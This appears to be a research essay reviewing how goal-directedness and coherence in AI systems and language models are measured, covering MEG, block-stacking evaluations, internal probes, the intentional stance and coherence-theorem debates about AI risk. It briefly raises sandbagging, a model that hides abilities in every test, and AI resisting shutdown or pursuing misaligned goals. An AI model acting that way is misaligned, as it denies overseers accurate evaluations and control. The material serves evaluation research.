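MEG for the true reward mostly fell as the goal covered more squares. More policies succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which also fits a narrower and more demanding goal. With only one goal square, the network should have been able to match the true reward's score of 37.8 but reached only 34.3, so the lower bound it gives can be noticeably too low.

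In another experiment, the agent took some of its actions at random. At a 10% error rate, MEG was only 2.4 for the true reward but 26.1 for an unknown goal. At 50%, the scores fell to 0.2 and 2.9. The low score for the true reward at 10% probably reflects the kind of mistakes the agent made. In MEG's models, a goal-seeker makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but this agent was as likely to make a mistake next to the cliff as anywhere else. Systems with the same error rate could therefore get very different scores, depending on which mistakes they make.

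### Can't or won't?

Suppose two mice both reach the cheese 80% of the time. One has a cold and smells the cheese on the wrong side one time in five. The other has a perfect sense of smell but doesn't always try to reach the cheese. If a researcher records only where the cheese was and where each mouse went, both mice score 0.28 bits, even though the mouse with the cold was trying as hard as it could.

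The hardest problem in measuring goal-directedness is that a system that fails to reach a goal may be unable to reach it or may not be pursuing it, and the failure can look the same either way. The formal measures allow for imperfect agents, so a clumsy system can still count as having a goal. But the error rate used by Orseau and colleagues and the $\beta$ in MEG both combine mistakes from lack of ability with mistakes from lack of effort. In Xu and Rivera's method, a weak planner that misses the best policy for every reward might be indistinguishable from a system that isn't pursuing any of them.

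MEG can measure goal-directedness more accurately if the researcher knows what each mouse smelled. The mouse with the cold always followed its nose, so its score rises to 1 bit, while the other mouse's score stays at 0.28 bits. But researchers seldom know what a system perceives, and a system could also fail because of bad planning or poor memory.

Psychologists can separate persistence from skill by asking people to solve anagrams that have no solution. Skill can't help, so the time someone spends trying measures their persistence. A language model may repeat the same step only because it is stuck in a loop, so models need other tests. One approach is to measure a model's abilities separately and then check whether it uses them. Another is to infer the model's beliefs from its internal activity.

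### How fully does a model use its abilities?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their formula compares what the system achieved with what it could have achieved:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of acting at random}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{result of acting at random}}$$

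Suppose a model has to choose two blocks and build the tallest tower it can. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm. Researchers test how accurately the model measures single blocks and predict from this that it could average 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it could achieve, which is $1.2/1.8\approx0.67$. A second model that also averages 16.2 cm, but measures less accurately and could do no better, scores 1 because it uses its full ability.

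The four tasks took place in a text-based world with three, four or five blocks. Blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Models could take any number of measurements.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating the height of one block |
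| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights and picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Work out the two equal towers and build them | The same, plus building requested towers |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build two equal towers | All of these |

To make building harder, the environment replaced a model's action with a random one 20% of the time, and sometimes added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

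To predict a model's result on Information Gathering, a simulation takes a set of blocks from the test and adds to each true height an error that the model made when estimating a height was its only task. It then picks the two blocks that seem tallest and records the true height of the tower they would make. The average of 10,000 simulations is the result the model should get if it measures as carefully within the larger task as it did when measuring was all it had to do.

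Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built a worse tower than it could have.

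Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They made mistakes on Plan and Execute but did about as well as their separate abilities predicted, so they scored close to 1. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build requested towers almost perfectly but did no better than the other models on the whole task, so they scored lower. Goal-directedness, at least by this measure, therefore differs from performance.

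The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This order also mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a 15-block tower after it fell down, though the Gemini models didn't fit. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable trait of a model rather than a result of the particular task. But all the tasks involved blocks, and Everitt and colleagues think that establishing this would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

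Changing the prompt had a moderate effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model whose results the paper reports for this test. It gathered information better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

Models may also do worse on the larger tasks because they lose track in long conversations. To check this, the team led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length can't fully explain the worse results, though it did seem to hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash on the Combined task.

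Two other problems are harder to rule out. A model may have all the separate abilities but not know how to combine them, which would make its score too low for reasons unrelated to effort. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. But on three of the four tasks, the prompt had to remind them that their first arrangement might not be the best.

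A model may also not try its hardest on the separate tests. In one run where its only task was to estimate a block's height, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three measurements. A hundred would have cut its typical error from about 0.5 cm to 0.1 cm. If the three measurements count as the limit of its ability, a model that is equally careless on the larger task will get a perfect score. The method can show that a model uses less of its ability on a large task than on a small one, but it can't show that any model is doing its best. A model that deliberately hid the same ability in every test would look fully goal-directed.

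The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model that consistently pursues those aims would take few measurements and score badly. Everitt and colleagues compare this to a person who weighs a task against the wish to save energy. A low score can therefore correctly indicate that a model isn't using its full ability without showing whether the model has no strong goal or has a different one.

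### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but also examined its internal activity. They gave the model a complete text map of a square grid, 7 to 15 squares wide, and it had to move to a goal one step at a time.

On average, 97.3% of the model's steps were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. All its steps were optimal when the grid had no interior walls, but only 66.6% were in mazes. Its results didn't change significantly when the team rotated or reflected the grids or swapped the start and the goal. These changes should have affected its results if it had relied on a crude habit such as usually going right.

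The most revealing behavioural tests used keys. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. The team then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In these grids, 75% of the model's wrong steps were towards the key. It probably didn't lack the ability to do the task, because it had solved the harder version every time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this sometimes interfered with the goal in the prompt.

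In another test, the model had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It succeeded in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without the key, a difference that could easily be chance.

To find out how the model represented the grid internally, the team trained *probes*, small classifiers used to read information from a model's internal activity. The best probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly. It was good at finding the approximate positions of the model and the goal but bad at finding walls. Even on the largest grids, its top prediction for each position was less than two squares off on average.

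These reconstructed maps help distinguish a lack of ability from a failure to pursue the goal. If the map places the goal on the model's left when it is really on the right, a step left is a mistake but is still consistent with pursuing the goal. Arghal and colleagues calculated the best steps on each reconstructed map and compared them with the model's steps. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one, ranging from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls. They conclude that inaccurate beliefs explain a substantial share of the model's failures.

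That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Some matches will be luck, since two of the four moves in an open grid are often equally good. More importantly, averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the model's steps were optimal on the real grid, but only 82.5% were optimal on the reconstructed grids. If the probes had recovered exactly what the model believed, you would expect the reconstructed grids to have the higher percentage. The researchers think this happened because they picked a single position each for the model and the goal when the probe's output was ambiguous. The match improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but more candidates also give any step more chances to count as correct.

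Other probes were used to predict the model's next moves. After the model finished reasoning, the best probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Before the model started reasoning, the probe's accuracy on the next move was only 41.5%, but it predicted sequences of five or more moves better than it did after reasoning. It got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model's internal activity contained some information about a route before the model had written any reasoning, although the probe could seldom recover much of the route.

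A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To show that the model acts on its internal map, researchers would have to change the map and see whether the model's steps change to match. The team made a preliminary attempt by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This had no effect when the team replaced activity in only one layer, at the places where the probes had read the map. The model's choices changed only when the team replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model named its move. The maps the probes recovered may therefore not be the beliefs that guided the model, so a wrong step that fits one of them could still be a failure of pursuit.

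## Does the answer depend on who is measuring?

To measure goal-directedness, a researcher has to choose which goals to consider and what to compare them with, and those choices can change the score a lot. Some researchers conclude that there is no fact about whether a system has a goal, only facts about how well a chosen description fits it. The simplest reason to think so is that for any behaviour, you can write a utility function that it maximises.

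### A utility function for a twitching robot

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that "this agent maximises some utility function" rules out no behaviour. Let a history $h$ be everything that has happened so far, and give the agent a point whenever it does what it in fact does:

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

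The agent gets a point at every step, and no other behaviour would earn more. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same argument about a single record of behaviour, since the agent could have a utility function that rates this history above any other.

Suppose a random number generator makes a robot twitch left or right each second, and it twitches left, right, right. You can write a utility function that gives a point for each twitch that matches this sequence, so the robot scores the maximum of three. If it had twitched right, left, left, you could have written a different function that it maximised. If it breaks down in the fourth second, you can add a point for that too. The function always fits because you write it after seeing the behaviour, so it can't help you predict the next twitch.

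Knowing what a system would do in every possible situation doesn't help much. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proved that for any system without randomness, some combination of a goal and a belief makes its behaviour the only optimal one. The proof ascribes to the system a belief that any other action would permanently end its chances of success. If a system moves truly at random and its mixture of moves is optimal, then each fixed sequence in the mixture is optimal too, so no goal makes the random behaviour the only optimal one. A goal that all behaviour satisfies equally well would still fit it, though.

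Shah concluded that coherence, in the sense of fitting a utility function, doesn't imply goal-directedness in the everyday sense. A reply on LessWrong, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, calls the argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Shah's argument leaves open whether AI systems will be goal-directed, but it shows that a case for expecting them to be needs other facts, such as how developers train them.

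### Limiting the goals

The claim has some content if utility can depend only on the final outcome. Suppose each twitch moves the robot one square left or right along a line. After ten twitches, it is back where it started in about a quarter of runs. If it preferred that square to all others, it could end there every time by moving five squares left and five right. Over many runs, the only utility function that fits is one that values every reachable square equally. If you exclude that function too, the robot doesn't maximise any utility function of this kind.

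But this restriction also excludes ordinary human aims. AI Impacts imagines an airline boasting that it has exploited a customer whose choices went in a circle. A traveller who buys a round trip finishes where she started, with less money. Her behaviour is incoherent if only her final location and bank balance count, but not if the trip counts too.

Tests of preference coherence depend on a similar decision. Researchers could find circular preferences only because they treated a kayak in one question as the same outcome as a kayak in another. If they had counted "a kayak when the alternative was a parrot" as a separate outcome, the preferences would not have been circular.

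Another option is to allow only simple utility functions. A function that rewards one exact sequence of 1,000 random twitches takes about 1,000 bits to write down, while "end at the starting square" is short. But "twitch left" is also short, so this rule still allows a robot that always twitches left, which seems aimless. What counts as short also depends on the language used to write the function, as it does for universal intelligence.

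Simplicity helps even less if the agent can make mistakes. *Policy Alignment* points out that you can ascribe any values to people if you assume the right kind of irrationality, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't seem to solve this. Even if an agent is perfectly rational, its behaviour may not separate its beliefs from its values. Someone who always carries an umbrella may think the chance of rain is 20% and rate getting soaked as a loss of 10, or think the chance is 40% and rate the loss as 5. Going without the umbrella has an expected loss of 2 in both cases, so both explain the habit equally well.

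### Dennett's test

Dennett's solution is to ask whether ascribing a goal to a system helps you predict what it will do. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to make such predictions. From the *physical stance*, you use what you know about the system's materials, as a cook does when predicting that a pot will burn. From the *design stance*, you assume that it works as its maker intended, so you can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

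The intentional stance gives correct predictions even for the lectern in Dennett's lecture room. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, it will stay put, and it does. But everyone already knew it would, and Dennett had made up the belief and the desire to fit. In chess, a player may have dozens of legal moves but only about half a dozen sensible ones, so assuming that she wants to win greatly narrows down her likely moves.

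Dennett argues that the intentional stance doesn't make agency depend on the observer's ignorance. Observers are free to adopt the stance or not, he says, but how well it works is "perfectly objective". Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Earth would never need to ascribe goals to anyone, but he thinks they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of his fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. Anyone who sees only particles won't see what these movements have in common.

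How much it helps to attribute a goal to a system still depends on what other explanation the observer has. *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, gives the rule that a thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. An engineer who knows this rule gains nothing by also attributing a goal to the thermostat, but a guest who has never seen inside the box benefits from doing so.

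Bennett's own test depends less on what the observer knows. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he points out that an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. No single mechanism covers all of these cases and nothing else, so the goal unifies facts that physiology would leave separate. A thermostat differs because one mechanism covers everything it does.

The choice of interpretation also matters less for more complicated systems. You could connect a simple thermostat to a water tank or a train, and the same internal state would be about the water or the train's speed. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for fuel. With each addition, fewer interpretations fit, until in practice only one does.

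*Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this to AI safety. It recommends asking how much sense it makes, given the information available, to treat a particular system as an agent, instead of debating whether future systems will "be agents".

### Four decisions about a thermostat

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the observer's choices affect more than the goal. They start from a common definition in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Checking each property requires a decision that the facts about the system don't settle. They call the four decisions together a *reference frame*.

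**Being an individual.** The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the thermostat could be the box on the wall or the box plus the boiler. For a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could include the random number generator and every layer, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that the best policy can depend on which boundary you choose.

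**Being the source of action.** A bird is the source of its wingbeats in a way that a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Formal methods for making this distinction need a list of variables, and the answer can depend on which variables are listed. If the list contains only the room's temperature and the boiler, cold air makes the boiler fire and the thermostat doesn't appear. If the list also contains the thermostat's setting, whether the same cold air makes the boiler fire depends on something inside the thermostat. *Agency in Physics* (2020) goes further and argues that calling something an agent means leaving out the physical causes that act on it.

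Any system can be assigned some goal that fits its behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything fits every system, because no behaviour scores better than any other. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as simplicity or Dennett's test.

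**Adapting.** The thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if its rule has to change.

Here are two possible frames for the same working thermostat:

| Decision | Generous frame | Strict frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Box and boiler | Box alone |
| Variables | Temperature, boiler and setting | Temperature and boiler |
| Goals that count | Any that fit its behaviour | Only those that predict better than a one-line rule |
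| Changes that count as adapting | Any change in output | Only a change of rule |
| Verdict | Agent | Not an agent |

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames for later work. They also call the choices "arbitrary", which claims more than they show. An observer may have to choose a frame even though some frames are much better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that an observer could select one by its predictive power.

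Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. They propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory and preserve the kind of information they receive, so apart from noise, you could work out the input from the output. Class II systems transform information irreversibly and may have memory, but they follow a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rule, which Kagan and colleagues consider necessary for agency.

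Their classes don't fully avoid the problem. Classical on/off thermostats are in Class I, but you can't work out the room's temperature from the fact that the heat is on. You can work out the input only if it is defined as "too cold or not" instead of the temperature, and that is a decision about how to describe the system. "Bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, are in Class II. Bennett's thermostat shows why two such devices might differ. At 68 degrees its heat may be on or off, depending on whether the room last reached 66 or 70, so it needs a kind of memory that a thermostat with a single threshold doesn't.

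According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), living things have goals that no observer gives them, because they compensate for disturbances and maintain the conditions for their own survival. A machine's goal usually comes from outside. This would answer the question better for a bacterium than for an AI model, which doesn't have to keep itself alive.

### Against reading goals from behaviour or internals

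*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It mainly criticizes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) and Xu and Rivera's classifiers.

Rajcic and Søgaard first imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, which seems right, because its behaviour doesn't show whether it is searching. A harder case is a mouse that reaches a black hole whichever way it turns. Whether the mouse's choice affects the outcome depends on whether the researcher counts the two routes as different outcomes. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that technical fixes could deal with cases like these.

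Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, now or later, for its own sake or to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. You can always add another condition to a goal, and if that condition held in every test, the behaviour fits the goal with or without it.

Interpreting behaviour is even harder when other agents are involved. If one mouse sees another move away from the cheese, the second mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To interpret the move, the first mouse has to model the second, which may be modelling the first. The standard methods for solving such problems quickly require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

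Looking inside the system has its own problems. Two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms, so a classifier trained on one may not work on the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that searches for something yellow may be pursuing cheese without representing cheese.

To illustrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. With enough data, the classifiers did no better than chance.

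This is weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a system, because it shows only that two kinds of classifier failed on raw weights. In Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment, probes that read a model's activity did reveal roughly where the goal was. It would also probably have been easy to identify each network's task by testing it on examples from both tasks.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would prefer to simulate many agents interacting and watch how goal-directed behaviour emerges. But someone would still have to choose the simulated world and decide which patterns count as goal-directed.

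### Is goal-directedness like velocity?

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference without being subjective. If you walk forwards at 1 metre per second in a train that moves at 30, your velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both numbers are correct, and anyone who knows which frame you mean can check them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends measures of goal-directedness in a similar way, arguing that they make the interpretation explicit by scoring behaviour relative to candidate objectives.

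This is a good answer to the objection that such a score is merely an opinion. The mouse that always turns left scored 0 for seeking the cheese and 1 bit for being on the left, and these results are compatible, just as the two velocities are. The survey raters' disagreement about coherence is harder to interpret, because nobody recorded which sense of the word each rater used.

But the comparison with velocity is limited, because no rule converts a score for one goal into a score for another. With velocity, if you know how fast you are moving relative to the train and how fast the train is moving, you can calculate your velocity relative to the ground. In ordinary utility theory, two functions that represent the same preferences differ only in their zero point and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, but McGregor and colleagues note that the goals they can ascribe to a single system may have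 little in common.

A score also doesn't show which goal is the system's own. *The Veto Variable* concedes that such measures show only that behaviour closely fits the pursuit of *some* goal.

Evidence can still favour one frame over another. If the cheese has always been on the left, "wants cheese" and "wants to be on the left" fit the mouse's behaviour equally well. Once the cheese is moved to the right, the two goals predict that the mouse will go opposite ways, and observers will agree on which way it went, whatever frame they started with. When nobody can run such a test, stating the frame lets others check the score but doesn't settle which goal to expect in new situations.

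### What a study should report

The left-turning mouse shows how much a reader needs to know to interpret a score. Its behaviour is the same in every row:

| Candidate goal | How often the cheese is on the left | Baseline | Score per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the cheese | Half the time | Chance | 0 bits |
| Get the cheese | 80% of the time | Chance | 0.28 bits |
| Get the cheese | Always | Chance | 1 bit |
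| Be on the left | Any | Chance | 1 bit |
| Get the cheese | 80% of the time | "Always turns left" | -0.72 bits |

A study should therefore list its candidate goals and what they may depend on, and describe the environments and how often each occurred. It should also name the baseline, because chance is easy to beat and a simple habit may explain the behaviour better than the goal does, as in the last row.

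A study of an AI system also has to state what it counts as the system. This might be the model alone, or the model with its instructions, its tools and a program that combines several attempts. The choice affects other measures too, since averaging several attempts can lower error-incoherence without changing the model.

Researchers should preregister these choices. Otherwise they could choose a frame that suits the results, just as you can write a utility function to fit the twitching robot's movements after seeing them. If two reasonable baselines lead to opposite answers, as they do for this mouse, the study should report both.

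## Do the measures test what the risk argument means?

Sohl-Dickstein defended the vague terms in his survey by arguing that the risk argument relies on the same ones. This defence has some force, because people who claim that superintelligent machines will be coherent, but won't define the word, can hardly object that a test uses the wrong definition.

A test can use the same word as an argument but measure something else. Suppose a doctor warns that strong tea, meaning tea with a lot of caffeine, keeps people awake. A researcher then asks tasters to rank teas by strength, and they go by flavour. A smoky tea can taste strong but contain little caffeine, so the researcher may find that "strong" teas hardly affect sleep even if the doctor is right.

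The survey tests the risk argument only if the raters all meant by "coherence" what the argument means by it. Their rankings differed widely, which is a reason to doubt that they shared a meaning. Sohl-Dickstein also concedes that they may have understood the terms differently from people who argue about superintelligence.

Researchers who use the later measures, error-incoherence and preference coherence, can't defend them by saying that their terms are only as vague as the risk argument's, because both measures have exact definitions. They have to show that the argument depends on the quantity they measured.

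### Where the argument got its words

The risk argument was made before there were AI agents capable enough to test it on. Its proponents reasoned in ordinary language from how people pursue goals and from decision theory's ideal rational agent. People who badly want something make plans, gather resources and resist interference, and the imagined paperclip machine does the same with far more ability. The ideal rational agent never needlessly gives up anything it values.

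Sohl-Dickstein says the usual method is to imagine that one part of a complex system, such as its intelligence, suddenly becomes infinite while the rest stays the same, and then to reason in words about what would follow. He calls this a great thought exercise but doesn't trust it without experiments. His PhD was in computational neuroscience, where clever theories of the brain contradicted one another, so many had to be wrong or irrelevant. They survived because experimenters couldn't record from enough neurons to refute any of them.

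His call for experiments is reasonable. But while the neuroscientists lacked data about brains, a test of the risk argument can fail even with plenty of data, if the data are about something else. To tell whether the data are relevant, we need to know which kind of coherence the argument's proponents expect, and why.

### Paying a penny to go in a circle

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes the best-known case for expecting AIs to maximize expected utility. It argues that agents whose choices don't fit the expected utility formula lose things they want.

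Suppose you prefer onions to pineapple on your pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. You are about to get a slice of mushroom pizza, and you pay a penny to have pineapple instead. You are then offered a free swap to onion, and another back to mushroom, and you accept both. You now have the slice you started with and one penny less. You have followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy (here, keeping the first slice) was better in some way you care about and worse in none.

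The same can happen without an obvious circle. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges could justify all three trades.

Yudkowsky also imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a limited budget. If Robert spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, but refuses a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save two more lives and have $900,000 left over by buying the machine instead. Apart from complications with very large purchases, he can avoid such waste only if his choices fit a consistent price per life. He may find the idea of such a price repugnant and never have one in mind, but still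 make consistent choices by rearranging the budget until he can't find any more lives to save.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But he thinks a powerful machine will look coherent to us if it makes no wasteful choices that humans can detect, even if it makes subtler mistakes.

This is an argument for preference coherence. It gives a reason to expect that a capable agent won't trade in circles, at least where doing so would lose it something it values, but no reason to expect that the agent will want only one thing, or something simple. Robert could value children, pensioners, music and clean corridors, and still spend his budget without waste. Survey raters who thought of coherence as having a single obvious purpose would have ranked him low, although he is the kind of agent Yudkowsky expects.

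### Are there any coherence theorems?

Yudkowsky presents his examples as simple members of a large family of "coherence theorems". Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that the family doesn't exist. He defines a coherence theorem as one showing that any agent whose behaviour doesn't fit expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. He then looked up the theorems that people usually cite:

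| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker-Jeffrey | Preferences that meet certain conditions fit expected utility | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | A set of bets can guarantee a loss for anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It doesn't mention preferences or dominated strategies |
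| Complete class | Policies that no other policy dominates maximise expected utility | It assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive |

Thornley mainly criticizes the completeness assumption. Your preferences are incomplete if, for example, you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't settle it.

The standard attempt to show that this is costly involves two choices. You can have the egg, but since you don't prefer it to the album, you may take the album. Someone then offers to trade you the egg minus a dollar for the album. You don't prefer the album to that either, so you may accept, and you end up a dollar worse off than if you had taken the egg at the start.

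But your preferences don't force you to accept. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. If you have turned down the egg, you then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. He argues that this policy protects an agent from every trap of this kind and never requires it to act against its preferences. His proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can plan ahead. He thinks that if an agent loses money because it lacks that knowledge or foresight, its preferences need not be at fault.

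*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) is the most careful defence of the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. As Thornley describes it, Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open, so the egg you turned down earlier is irrelevant. But Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while the risk argument needs a prediction about what machines will do. A machine that remembers what it turned down and acts on that memory will avoid the loss, whether or not it counts as rational. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions also assume completeness, so they don't apply to a machine with incomplete preferences.

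Critics mostly accepted the logic and objected to the framing. One commenter on Thornley's post proved a small theorem about an agent that can say how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. He showed that if no loop of trades extracts money from the agent, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley replied that this rules out circular preferences but doesn't establish a utility function. The commenter acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent must name a price for every pair of worlds.

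One objection to *There are no coherence theorems* on LessWrong was that nobody believed the theorems proved such a strong claim about AI. Thornley answered that he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility would follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up by another writer, tries to state the underlying claim precisely and prove it false in general.

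A more interesting reply is that Thornley's agent, if it runs for long enough, may behave as though its preferences were complete, even if it represents them internally as incomplete. This is because each time it turns something down, its policy limits what it may choose later. Thornley called this a great point and said he was still working out his view. Another commenter noted that the policy takes memory, which the agent might put to better use, and that it works only where others respect a refusal, so it wouldn't protect a sheep from a wolf.

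Thornley seems right that the theorems don't show what people have cited them for. A weaker, informal version of the argument still holds, since an agent that wastes what it values has a reason to stop. But commenters suggest that a capable AI might keep incomplete preferences, either because completing them could take too much computation or because it might copy them from people, whose preferences are incomplete too.

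Thornley's policy depends on remembering earlier offers, so a choice experiment that asks each question in a fresh conversation can't test it. A model could choose haphazardly between eggs and albums on such a questionnaire and still be impossible to exploit in a series of trades it can remember.

### Does coherence lead to a dangerous goal?

As Shah argued, advanced AI systems would not necessarily be goal-directed even if they had coherent preferences. The commenter who proved the small theorem agrees, but thinks there are other plausible reasons to expect goal-directedness.

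Grace's doubts from 2022 apply here, because she distinguishes the mild goal-directedness that companies want from the zealous kind that makes most goals deadly. Her distinction is also a problem for the shared-vagueness defence. If the argument uses "goal-directed" in the mild sense in one step and the zealous sense in another, a test can't share the argument's sense of the term, because the argument has two.

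A measurement of goal-directedness in the mild sense can then seem to support a step in the risk argument that needs the stronger sense. Everitt and colleagues, for example, measured how fully models use their abilities when asked to stack blocks. A perfect score would show that a model applies all its ability to the task it was given, but not that it would resist being switched off halfway through or have any goal once the tower is finished.

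One reply tries to make the risk argument without a strong sense of either word. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thinks it is normal for any mind to have opinions about how things should be. If you live next to an anthill and are more capable than the colony, the ants' opinions will soon stop mattering. Humanity would be in the ants' position with advanced AI. The same commenter doubts that minds get ever better at pursuing one grand goal, since people take up new projects that needn't fit their old ones.

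The anthill example shows that danger doesn't require a single fixed goal, but it doesn't fully answer Grace's argument. Many anthills survive near people who have no use for the ground. The harm to the ants depends on how much of their surroundings people want to change and how hard they try, which is what Grace means by the strength of goal-directedness.

### Ten times 0.9 and a hundred times 0.3

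You could also accept that smarter systems are less coherent and still think they will be more dangerous. What matters for the risk argument is how much a system can bring about, which in Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula is its capability times the share that it applies coherently:

$$10\times0.9=9\qquad\qquad 100\times0.3=30$$

The system with a capability of 100 is a third as coherent as the one with a capability of 10, but it has more than three times the effective power. It would have less only if its coherence fell below 9%.

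Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges this possibility, and his survey couldn't rule it out because it only ranked the entities. Yet he concludes from the survey, in his introduction, that the superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal is unlikely. That conclusion requires coherence to fall proportionally faster than capability rises, which the survey doesn't show.

The formula leaves out two effects, each of which helps a different side of the argument. It treats incoherent effort as wasted, although a hot mess also undoes its own work. If half of the stronger system's other 70 units worked against its goal, its net progress would be $30-35=-5$. The formula also ignores the harm that misdirected effort can do to people around the system. The stronger system's 70 misdirected units could cause a lot of damage, while the weaker system has only one unit to misdirect.

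The commenter who used the anthill example is willing to suppose that a nematode is more coherent than a human, and a human more coherent than the first machine that is much smarter than us. Even then, the commenter says, an emerging civilisation of orcas would be safest living alongside the nematode and in most danger alongside the machine. If that order of danger is right, a measure that ranks the nematode as most coherent is measuring something other than danger.

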